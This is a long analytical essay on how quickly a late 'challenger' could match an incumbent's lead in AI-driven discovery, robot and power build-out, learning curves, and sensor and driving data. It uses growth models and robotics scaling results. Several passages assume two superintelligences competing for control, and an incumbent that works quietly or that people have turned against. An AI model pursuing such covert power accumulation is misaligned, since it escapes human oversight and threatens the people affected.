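In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) announced a result that came from old observations. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a large DNA database. After 21 hours, they had found a group of enzymes next to repeated stretches of DNA that resemble CRISPR. One agent spotted the repeats "by eye", according to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026).

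As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes did. The DNA can suggest possible functions, but biologists normally have to make the enzymes and test them to find out which is right. The agents found something new to study in less than a day, but the laboratory work could easily take months.

Scientists also disagreed about who deserved the credit. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to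 them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

If the two groups found the same system independently, discoveries in public data probably give an incumbent only a short lead, since a challenger could run the same search in a day. If the Copenhagen work influenced the search, the result is weaker evidence of what AI can find by itself, and private results can leak through the AI systems researchers consult.

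### More ideas than tests

In a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, the backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for about 41% and shrunk for about 25% (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science*). Around 44% said that in the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. Hall warns that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

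A growing backlog of hypotheses isn't necessarily a problem if AI can rank them well, because scientists can leave the bad ones untested. But scientists don't yet seem to trust AI enough to do this. Among those who save time by using it, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

The survey is also limited evidence of how far AI can replace experiments, because scientists mostly use AI for other things. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use.

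### The incumbent can reason too

The incumbent can do anything a challenger can do with clever reasoning, and it has more data to reason from. Better reasoning can therefore either close or widen the gap between them.

Better analysis can first make a lead in data more useful and then make it unnecessary. Suppose the challenger has 100 measurements of a new material and the incumbent has 400. If designing a reliable engine part takes 1,000 measurements, neither can do it. If better analysis reduces the requirement to 200, only the incumbent can. If further improvement reduces it to 80, both can, and the incumbent's extra 300 measurements no longer matter for that part. Simulation may have had the same effect on nuclear weapons design. It first made a large archive of test data more useful, and it may now let countries with small archives design reliable weapons too.

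Reasoning helps the challenger catch up only where extra data adds little. Six questions help to identify such fields:

1. Do known laws determine the answer, and can a computer work it out faster than the experiment would run? If so, the challenger may not need the data at all.
2. Do the competing explanations disagree about data that already exist? If they do, more thought may settle the question. If they don't, somebody has to collect new data.
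3. Does the public record contain similar cases? AlphaFold 3 did much better on the full drug-binding benchmark than on the cases least like its training data.
4. Do predictions stop improving as the data grow?
5. Do small errors grow quickly? If so, even much better measurements let the incumbent see only a little further ahead.
6. Can the challenger cover what it doesn't know with a safety margin or an adjustable design, and does it have the materials to spare?

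The challenger can estimate the answer to the fourth question without seeing the incumbent's data. It can train a model on half of its own data, then on all of it, and compare the results. If doubling the data barely helped, doubling it again probably won't help much. But this test can be misleading if the incumbent has collected a different kind of data. For example, a challenger that has data only on ordinary proteins might gain nothing from data on more of them, while the incumbent learns a great deal from a few hundred unusual ones.

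For a challenger two years behind, the answers might look roughly like this:

| Question | Can reasoning replace new experiments? | Value of the incumbent's extra data |
|---|---|---|
| Is a new algorithm correct? | Almost entirely | Very low |
| What shape is an ordinary protein? | Mostly | Low |
| How does an unfamiliar drug bind to an unfamiliar protein? | Partly | Possibly high |
| How does a new battery age over two years? | Partly | High |
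| Which theory of particle physics is right? | Only if existing data can distinguish them | Low, unless it has built a better accelerator |
| What will the weather be in two months? | No | Low |
| What does a new drug do to people over ten years? | Only partly | Limited, because it has had only two years |

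## How long it takes to match factories, power and robots

A challenger that has copied the incumbent's designs still has to build its own factories and power stations. How soon it can match the incumbent's capacity depends on the delay before its first plants open, how fast its capacity grows after that, and which input runs short first. Leaving shortages aside, the time it needs is roughly

T = L + d × log₂(K/k)

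where L is the delay before the first plants open, k is what those plants can make, d is the time capacity takes to double, and K is the capacity to match.

Suppose the incumbent can make a million humanoid robots a year when the challenger arrives, and the challenger's first plants will make 250,000 a year. The challenger must double its capacity twice to reach a million. If its plants open after eight months and capacity then doubles every eight months, it will get there after 24 months. If the plants take 24 months to open, it will get there after 40. This time, T, is the incumbent's lead in clock time. The two won't be level when it has passed, because the incumbent will have grown in the meantime.

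### The delay before the first plant opens

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how long it would take to build a robot factory. They think it would take six to nine months in China if money were not a constraint, compared with the usual ten to twelve for Chinese factories. They base this on Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, because car assembly is fairly similar to robot assembly. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more.

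A challenger with an ordinary industrial base can avoid much of the Western delay because it has car plants to convert. Denain and Rivière estimate that a full conversion in the United States would take 6 to 10 months. Ford switched a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

The incumbent faces the same delays. If it built only on new sites in the West, its first factory might open just as a challenger two years behind it arrives.

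A challenger could also build its factories at the same time. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. A large country has that many workers. If it also had the machinery and parts, it could build all 20 in the time it takes to build one.

Shortening the construction period itself is more expensive. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar write that for the number of robots to double in five months, builders would have to finish factories in weeks instead of one to two years, roughly a fiftyfold speed-up. They expect this to add very large costs and think it probably needs new technology. They expect little extra cost if the doubling takes two years.

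A one-off construction delay does not put a challenger permanently further behind. Suppose each side opens its first factory nine months after starting and another every month after that, and the challenger starts two years late. The day before the challenger opens its first factory, the incumbent has 24 and the challenger's position looks hopeless. The count is 25 to 1 when that factory opens, 49 to 25 two years after the opening, and 121 to 97 eight years after it. The challenger is two years behind throughout, and the nine months of construction add nothing to that lag because both sides go through them.

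A delay in building the first plant does lasting harm to the challenger if it is longer than the incumbent's was. If the incumbent's first plant took 8 months and the challenger's takes 24, the challenger falls another 16 months behind. If capacity doubles every year, the challenger then has about 40% of the capacity it would otherwise have had, for as long as both keep growing at that rate. This setback happens only once and does not recur with each new factory.

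### How fast production grows in an emergency

To estimate growth after the first plants open, Denain and Rivière looked at cases where war suddenly raised demand. The last column converts their annual multipliers into doubling times.

| Product | Annual growth before | Annual growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 8 months |
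| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1× | 1.7× | 16 months |

In the most comparable cases, the shock raised the annual multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar shock today would give doubling times of 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for established products such as drones and robotic arms. Humanoids are harder to judge. Their recent doubling time of six months may not last, because manufacturers made only about 16,000 in 2025, mostly for research and marketing.

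If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Drone production responds faster to demand. Ukraine started with small workshops and increased its production to millions of drones a year.

These estimates assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run everything, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots, so they are a better guide to the first year or two of a build-up than to later years. A superintelligence would presumably manage a factory better than people do, but it is unclear how much that would speed up the build-up.

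### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar divide an industrial explosion into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It watches them through phones or other sensors, tells them how to do each task better, and reorganises whole firms. The two guess that individual workers could become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that twice as many people would do manual work once AI had taken over the desk jobs. Together, these rough guesses imply about ten times today's physical output. This stage needs hardly any new machinery, so a challenger with willing human workers could begin it straight away. An incumbent that people had turned against might have to do without it.

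In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways that the number of robots would at first double about once a year:

- **Capital:** in 2022, US manufacturers produced about half as much value as their physical capital was worth, which suggests that capital could reproduce itself in two years. Good AI management might make it two to four times as productive, which shortens this to a year or less.
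- **Wages:** a robot that works day and night might do $240,000 worth of work a year and cost $100,000 to make, so it would pay for itself in five months. Having to build new factories in a hurry lengthens this to between one and two years, and free AI labour for design and management brings it back to about one.

Elsewhere, the same note gives the initial doubling time as "a few years", so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

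The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost anything. Smaller things can copy themselves faster. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests days or weeks as the limit on how quickly these machines could double.

On these figures, growth would also speed up. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the three after that take nine months.

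### Binder's calculation

Damon Binder reaches a similar doubling time from much more detailed data. Binder uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Aluminium smelters, for instance, buy electricity, ore and machining. *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, the technical version, uses the 398 industries for which the data match.

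The calculation adds how much equipment and building space each industry needs and how fast these wear out. It then replaces every worker with computing power, and with a robot where the work is physical. A robot body costs $30,000 in the central case and does the work of about four full-time employees, because it rarely stops. Finally, the calculation finds the mix of industries that would let the whole economy grow fastest if it reinvested everything it made. In symbols,

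x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of each industry, A gives the materials and services each unit of output uses up, D the replacement of worn-out capital, B the capital each unit of output requires, and g the growth rate. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the largest possible g.

With only one industry, the equation is easy to solve. Suppose $1 of capital makes $1 of machinery a year, and doing so uses 40 cents of materials and wears out 10 cents of the capital. That leaves 50 cents to invest, so capital grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and doubles in about 17 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and because there would be nobody to staff extra factories.

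The full calculation finds that the economy would double in about ten and a half months if plants ran at emergency rates. Allowing for poorer ores and for construction time lengthens this to 1.2 years, and typical assumptions about consumption lengthen it to 2.2 years. An economy that ran its plants no harder than now would double in just over two years even if the robots and computers cost ten times as much.

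Binder's and Forethought's estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker support than it would otherwise be. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting Forethought's capital-based estimate, and both calculations start from American data on what factories produce and what they are worth.

Construction time matters more the faster an economy grows. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* shows why with a simple model. If capital produces new capital at a rate a, but each new piece takes a time τ to start working, the growth rate g satisfies

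g = a × e^(−gτ)

Machines that can make their own equivalent in a year (a = 1) double in about eight months without a lag and in about twelve with a six-month lag. Making them four times as productive would cut the doubling time to about two months without the lag, but only to about five months with it. Beyond a certain point, then, better machines help much less than quicker construction. This helps the challenger if the incumbent's main advantage is better machines.

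Binder also thinks that an automated economy could double in four to eight months by switching to other existing methods, including older ones. A 1947 steel mill, for example, needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery, which would suit an owner with plenty of cheap robots. It might also suit a challenger with many human supporters and few machines.

### The slow first doubling

An economy cannot grow at these rates straight away, because today's factories make too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models the change and finds that output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because it is now small compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity is the slowest essential sector to grow in its model. It is already a large part of the economy, so there is little spare capacity elsewhere to redirect towards it, and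 power stations require a lot of capital.

Electricity output takes 2.4 years to double even with every plant running day and night and new capital working as soon as it is built. Realistic construction times raise that to about four years. Stripping existing buildings and machines for parts saves a few months at most, because people are still using most of them and much of the rest is housing.

So an incumbent two years ahead would probably have less than twice the electricity it started with. It could have many times more robots, since it began with almost none, but they would have to share a power supply that had grown much less.

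All of this assumes somebody redirects a whole national economy. Part 2 also considers investors who build a separate automated sector with a fixed share of GDP. If they invest 13% of GDP, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1%, it takes about twelve. An incumbent that had to work quietly might manage only the smaller share. A challenger with open government backing could start two years later, invest 13%, and still double output about five years before the incumbent.

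### What critics dispute

*The limits to explosive growth*, an essay from the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), argues that models of explosive growth depend on a "knife edge". If each addition to capital brings in even slightly less output than the one before, growth eventually slows. The essay is about models by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu, but Binder's calculation also assumes that doubling the inputs doubles the output.

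Diminishing returns to capital matter less for a challenger trying to catch up than for the long-run future of the economy. If output rises with capital to the power of 0.9, output per unit of capital falls by only 13% after two doublings of capital, but by half after ten. Binder does account for one kind of diminishing return, the need to mine poorer ores, and finds that metals make little difference. Oil is a more serious constraint, because quadrupling the economy's capital would use up most of what is left. Without fossil fuels, the automated economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

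The economists Jones and Tonetti instead assume that every task is essential, so total production stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen could do the last one. But that only works if those people cooperate. An incumbent with no human help would be held up from the first day by any task its robots couldn't do, while the challenger's supporters could do that task by hand.

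Some readers of part 1 doubt that anyone would buy so many goods, such as a new car every other day. Others reply that an arms race has no natural limit, which seems right for two superintelligences competing for control. One commenter raises a more worrying doubt, that doubling advanced chip production every year could be the main bottleneck because the industry is complex and has long lead times. Binder answers that chips would be a small share of total capital, but concedes not having looked at them in detail. Chips could delay everything else even if they were a small share of the cost, so this seems the strongest objection to check progress against in the first few doublings.

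None of these critics shows that full automation would leave growth unchanged. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed several strands of research in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and concluded that automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically.

### Which input runs short first

Denain and Rivière compared the number of each part a humanoid robot needs with the number the world now makes. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs six, so the world could make at most 500,000 humanoids a year even if every planetary reducer went into one. Cycloidal reducers set the same limit (2 million a year, with four in each robot). Very dexterous hands could triple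 the number of reducers per robot, which would lower the limit to about 170,000 humanoids a year.

In the earlier example, the challenger would reach 500,000 robots a year after 16 months and then stall, unless reducer production had doubled by then. It could prevent this by starting to build reducer factories on its first day. Reducers don't require the extreme precision or clean rooms that chips do, and Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand were high enough. A shortage the challenger can foresee may therefore cause no delay. But the incumbent might have bought up the existing supply, in which case even the challenger's first 250,000 robots would be delayed.

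Power and chips look harder to match. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published its annual outlook in November 2026. It finds that slow grid connections and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging (joining processor and memory chips into one working unit) are holding back data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) calls power grids the main bottleneck, ahead of AI chips, and reports that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts.

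More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide are waiting for a grid connection, according to IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report*. *The IEA Weighs in* cites lead times from an earlier IEA report of two to three years for transformers, five for gas turbines and one to two for high-end memory. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

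Most of a five-year lead time for a turbine is spent waiting in a queue, so ordering first does not necessarily give a five-year advantage. Part 3 of Binder's series therefore excludes this backlog and counts only the time a manufacturer needs to make the turbine. A government that backed the challenger could move it to the front of the queue, at the expense of other customers. The queue would protect the incumbent only if the incumbent had already received its turbines, or if nobody would break its contracts.

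The queues also show how far today's power industry is from Binder's model. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that demand will grow 3.6% in 2026. At that rate, demand would double in about 20 years. Doubling supply in four years would require growth of about 19% a year.

Data centres can generate their own power from gas, but the IEA calculates that a reliable supply needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site uses, and turbines are scarce. Solar panels and batteries avoid the wait for turbines. Binder's figures suggest that relying on them slows growth somewhat, but a challenger might accept that to start sooner.

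### Learning by doing

Factories get better with practice. In *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936), the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% every time the total number built doubled. The general form, known as Wright's law, is

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first × n^(−b)

With a 20% learning rate, b is 0.32. If the first robot costs $100,000, the second costs $80,000, the fourth $64,000 and the thousandth about $11,000. Halving the cost takes just over three doublings. In the figures Forethought collected, the average for the whole economy is about the same, but the range is from a fifth of a doubling for computer chips to ten for some chemicals and energy technologies.

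Suppose the incumbent has made 1.6 million robots and the challenger 100,000. The incumbent is four doublings ahead, so if each doubling cuts the cost of a robot by 20%, the challenger's next robot costs 2.4 times as much as the incumbent's (1/0.8⁴). The gap depends on the ratio of the two totals, so when the challenger has made 1.6 million and the incumbent 3.2 million, the challenger's next robot costs only 25% more.

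This assumes that nobody learns from anyone else's production. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied memory chips and found learning rates averaging 20%. A firm learned about three times as much from making another chip itself as from a rival making one. If robots were similar, the challenger would learn as much from the incumbent's 1.6 million robots as from building about 530,000 itself, and would pay only 36% more per robot than the incumbent instead of 2.4 times as much. But chip makers share suppliers and hire each other's engineers, so less would spill over from a secretive incumbent.

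Shipyards in the Second World War are another good test, because many of them built the same cargo vessel, the Liberty ship. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, found that yards which opened later started out more productive than the early yards had. Once a yard was running, it no longer seemed to gain from what other yards learned. Yards also lost know-how quickly. By one estimate from the same data, a yard that stopped building would have kept only about 3% of its know-how after a year, but Peter Thompson later reanalysed the records and found a much slower loss.

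The late yards began with some of the early yards' experience, which is encouraging for a challenger. The forgetting is less encouraging, because an incumbent that keeps its skills in computer files would lose very little.

### Ageing against accumulation

Old machines can become unimportant before they wear out. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimates how much work the world's AI chips could do running AI agents. If capacity grows 4.6-fold each year, the original chips make up about 22% of the total after one year (1/4.6) and about 5% after two. Epoch expects growth to slow.

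A latecomer buys only the newest chips, so it can catch up fast if it can buy as many as the incumbent does. Suppose the incumbent's capacity keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, and the latecomer starts with nothing but matches every purchase. The latecomer would have 78% of the incumbent's capacity after one year and 95% after two.

The same calculation gives the wrong answer for machines that build their own successors. Part 3 points out that an economy that doubles every year grows more than a billionfold during a machine's 30-year life, so the machine soon becomes a negligible part of the total. But the incumbent's first thousand robots would still matter after they wore out, because they would have built the next thousand.

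How long the incumbent's lead lasts therefore depends on where new capacity comes from. Rapid growth wipes out the lead within a year or two if both sides buy from the same outside suppliers, but the ratio between them lasts if each can grow only by using what it already owns. In the two-year case, chips probably fit the first pattern for as long as independent chip makers will sell to the challenger. Robots start in the first pattern and move to the second as robot factories come to supply their own parts, machines and power.

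## What sensors and machine fleets gather that cannot be gathered later

A challenger can build a power station later or repeat a battery test, but it can't measure last year's air. The incumbent's sensors and robots will have recorded two years of events that happened only once.

Those sensors and robots give the incumbent a record of the past, a view of the present, and data for training machines such as robots and self-driving cars. A latecomer's chances of catching up are very different for each of the three.

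### A record of the past

In March 1958, Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. His first reading was 313 parts per million (ppm), and the level reached 432 ppm in May 2026, according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026). He discovered that the level peaks every May and falls as northern plants grow. His son Ralph Keeling, who now directs the programme, writes in *Donald Trump's war on climate science has staggering implications* (2025) that by the 1960s these measurements had provided the first unequivocal evidence that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was building up.

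If nobody had taken those readings, scientists could still have recovered part of the record from air trapped in Antarctic ice. *Law Dome Ice Core 2000-Year CO2, CH4, and N2O Data* (MacFarling Meure, Etheridge and colleagues, 2010) gives a CO2 level of 316.3 ppm for 1959. NOAA, the US agency for weather and oceans, reports an average of 315.98 ppm from direct measurements that year, so a latecomer could have found the level almost exactly.

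The yearly cycle would have been lost, because each sample of that ice mixes air from a span of 10 to 12 years. Rubino, Etheridge and colleagues (2019), in *Revised records of atmospheric trace gases CO2, CH4, N2O, and δ13C-CO2*, explain that air keeps moving through the packed snow for years before bubbles seal it in. Law Dome, where this ice comes from, gets so much snow that its ice separates the years better than any other site's. Ice from another part of Antarctica gives carbon dioxide values about 3 ppm higher on average, which is more than the gas now rises in a year and a half, and nobody has fully explained the difference.

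Air trapped in ice would be of little use to someone who had missed only the last two years of atmospheric measurements. In one Law Dome core drilled in 1993, the newest trapped air dated from 1979. Scientists could pump newer air from the snow above the ice, but each sample mixed air from about five years.

The Mauna Loa CO2 record has a short gap. An eruption cut the observatory's power on 28 November 2022, and a replacement instrument on a neighbouring volcano started work on 14 December, according to Monroe's *Update on CO2 readings commencing at Maunakea*. A NOAA spokesman told Voice of San Diego that nobody had samples of the air that passed over the island in that period. He didn't expect this to matter much, because the record was over 60 years long and NOAA measures greenhouse gases in many other places. Spain's weather agency, AEMET, also noted in *Atmospheric CO2 monitoring continues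 despite Mauna Loa volcanic disruption* that other stations provide the same information.

The replacement site was about 800 metres higher, so its readings were not quite interchangeable with the old ones. The team planned to run both instruments for at least a year to compare them. A challenger that wanted to extend somebody else's record with its own sensors might need a similar overlap.

A challenger would be in much the same position as NOAA after the eruption. Other people's satellites, weather stations and earthquake detectors would have kept running during the two years, and the challenger could use their records. It would lack only what the incumbent alone had measured, such as conditions inside the incumbent's factories or a rare event that no one else's instruments were close enough to record.

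A challenger's supporters could also store samples and recordings now and analyze them later. The Law Dome dataset includes results from an archive of Tasmanian air that Australian scientists began in 1978. Scientists can still test that air for gases that nobody thought to measure when it was collected. Storing air, soil, blood samples or raw video is cheap compared with building a factory, so it seems a sensible precaution for anyone who expects to need a challenger.

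### How quickly old readings lose their value

Suppose the incumbent and a challenger two years behind it take equally accurate readings at the same rate and want to measure a steady trend, such as the yearly rise in carbon dioxide. If the errors in the readings are independent, the error in the estimated trend is proportional to

T^(−1.5)

where T is the length of the record. When the challenger has one year of readings and the incumbent has three, the incumbent's estimate is 5.2 times as accurate. When they have ten and twelve years, it is 1.3 times as accurate, and with 50 and 52 years the difference is only 6%.

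Data can also go out of date. For *Time and the Value of Data* (2022), Valavi, Hestness and colleagues trained a language model on Reddit posts from different periods and tested how well it predicted the next word in recent ones. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of text was worth only 50 megabytes of new text. If the loss were steady, two-year-old text would keep about 82% of its value, but Valavi and colleagues warn against assuming a steady rate because large datasets lose proportionally more than small ones. They also prove that even an infinite amount of outdated data can be worth only a finite amount of new data, so a latecomer with enough recent data can do better than a rival with a huge old archive.

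The ageing of old data helps a challenger less if its rival is still collecting. *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2022) finds that a faster flow of new data can make up for the ageing of the old. An incumbent with four times as many sensors as the challenger will also have four times as much fresh data, however quickly old data expire.

Data go out of date at different rates, depending on what they describe. A measurement of the strength of steel stays accurate, while a map of the world's factories would soon be wrong if industry were doubling every year. The 1958 carbon dioxide reading has arguably become more valuable over time, because it shows where the rise started.

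### A view of the present

To know what is happening now, a challenger doesn't need the incumbent's old readings. It needs enough sensors in the right places.

Each extra sensor tends to add less than the one before. *Submodularity in Action* (2020) illustrates this with sensors that each cover a circle of ground. A new sensor adds less new ground to a large network than to a small one, because more of its circle overlaps with circles already there. If the sensors are scattered at random, the fraction of the ground they cover is about

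1 − e^(−c)

where c is the combined area of all the circles divided by the area to be watched. Suppose the challenger has enough sensors for c to be 1.21, and the incumbent has four times as many. At random, the challenger covers 70% of the ground and the incumbent 99%. But if the challenger arranges its sensors in a honeycomb pattern, it covers everything, so the incumbent's other sensors add no ground at all.

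Real ground is uneven, and finding the best arrangement of sensors can take too much computation. A simple method is to place each sensor where it adds the most new coverage. *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses a known result that this method achieves at least 63% of the coverage of the best arrangement with the same number of sensors. Placement is a reasoning problem, so the challenger should be as good at it as the incumbent.

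More sensors can still help the incumbent look more often, or keep watching after some fail. How much this helps depends on how quickly what it is watching can change. Suppose a rival's factory takes eight months to build. If the incumbent notices it after one month and needs four months to respond, it has three months to spare. Looking daily instead of weekly would gain it at most six more days. If the rival is launching drones, even an hour's delay could be too long.

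Early notice is therefore very valuable, but it loses almost all of that value once the deadline for a response has passed. A view from above also may not show what happens inside a building. For example, a car plant that has switched to making robots may look the same as before.

A challenger could watch the incumbent to see which projects were worth copying, and could buy satellite images before it had satellites of its own. Public archives, such as the US Landsat archive, which goes back to 1972, would help it spot what had changed.

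### Driving data

A fleet of cars or robots collects data as it works, and its owner can use that data to train better driving systems or robots. If better machines attract more customers or do more work, the fleet grows and collects more data. How long the owner's lead lasts depends on how much each extra hour of data improves the machines.

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested this at the chip company NVIDIA. They trained a simple system to predict a car's path from camera images, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of human driving. The measure of error was the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions three seconds later. Their results fit the curve

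error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^(−0.396)

on a scale where the error after 16 hours of data is about 1. At 8,192 hours, the error is 0.581. Four times as much data would lower it by less than 3%, and unlimited data by less than 7%. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 5% improvement would take another 273,000 hours, and note that forecasts of this kind had tended to be too optimistic.

The model's small size was part of the problem. A larger one matched its performance with about 3,000 hours of data, 63% less than the original used. But in a simulator, the distance the system could drive before leaving the road stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, at about one kilometre. Naumann and colleagues blame this partly on the system's lack of practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

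Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had better results in simulation. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. As they trained larger models on more data, failures in simulated traffic kept falling. They found that the best amount of data grows with compute raised to the power of 0.44, so ten times the compute calls for about 2.8 times the data. Prediction error had started to flatten, which could mean that the models were nearing the limit of what anyone can predict, or only that the dataset was too small.

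The strongest argument for a large fleet is that it encounters rare dangers more often. A hazard that occurs once every million miles will come up, on average, ten times in 10 million miles of driving and 200 times in 200 million. Such events barely affect averages over ordinary driving, but whether a car is safe without a human driver may depend on how it handles them.

### Did the larger fleet win?

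The number of cars on the road does not seem to decide, by itself, which company leads in self-driving. Tesla has sold millions of cars with cameras and Waymo has a far smaller fleet of specially equipped taxis, yet Tesla is not well ahead.

Waymo's cars have driven over 200 million miles autonomously and Tesla's robotaxis just over 10 million, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Tesla did not make clear whether its figure includes miles with a human supervisor. Waymo also leads the United States in paid driverless rides and the number of cities served.

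Tesla is growing quickly from a small base. Its miles without a supervisor in the car rose from 380,000 in late July 2026 to over a million by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). For one week in October, its taxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's, though Waymo's still drove seven times as many nationally, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026).

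Tesla's much larger fleet of ordinary cars has not yet put it ahead of Waymo, but this doesn't show that its data are worthless. Waymo started earlier, uses more kinds of sensor, and has driven more driverless miles, which may be the more useful kind. Waymo argues that gradually improving a driver-assistance system is a "false summit" on the way to full self-driving (Lambert 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*), but it has an obvious interest in saying so.

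### Training robots without a fleet

Robots seem to gain more from extra data than NVIDIA's driving system did, but most of that data can come from people. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot with human-like hands on video from head-mounted cameras that people wore as they worked. The robot's average score on difficult tasks, such as sorting cards and unscrewing bottle caps, rose from 30% with 1,000 hours of video to 71% with 20,000 hours, or about 9 percentage points for each doubling.

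The gains may be smaller at larger scales. *ZEGO* (2026) describes Dyna-2, a project that increased its human video from 1,000 to 1,000,000 hours. Its average score on 14 robot tasks rose from 20% to 53%, or about 3 percentage points for each doubling of the video. The tasks differed, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

Human video can even be better than robot data. In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on 5,000 hours of either human video or robot data, then gave both versions the same small set of robot demonstrations. The two versions predicted the robot's correct movements about equally well on tasks similar to the demonstrations, but on new tasks the version trained on human video had a 20% lower error. Extra robot data hardly helped on the new tasks.

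Ma and colleagues think this is because people do many different things in many places, while researchers mostly record robots in laboratories. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) supports this explanation. Robots handled unfamiliar situations better when they had trained with more objects and in more places, but more demonstrations with the same objects and places produced no clear pattern of improvement. An incumbent whose robots repeat the same jobs in the same factories might therefore learn much less than its total robot-hours suggest.

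A challenger would still need some robots, since people's hands don't move exactly as a robot's do, but it might not need many. Zheng and colleagues used only 4 hours of general robot data, along with 50 hours of matching human data, to adapt their model to the robot's body. The model could then fold a shirt with 88% success after one robot demonstration and 100 human ones.

Simulation can replace some of the remaining practice. Ten thousand simulated robots running at normal speed gain 240,000 hours of experience a day, and none breaks. Engineers often vary the friction, weights and lighting in a simulator so the robot learns to handle a range of conditions, one of which should be close to reality. This works well for walking, where the physics is fairly simple, and less well for cloth, liquids and anything else that is hard to simulate accurately. The NVIDIA result also suggests that good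 predictions on recorded data may not carry over to a simulator, or vice versa.

### Two years behind

Suppose the incumbent has run 100,000 robots for 20 hours a day for a year. They would have recorded 730 million hours, compared with about a million in the largest collection of human video that Ma and colleagues list. If each doubling of data continued to add 3 points on Dyna-2's tests, and robot data were as useful as human video, the extra data would be worth nearly 30 points.

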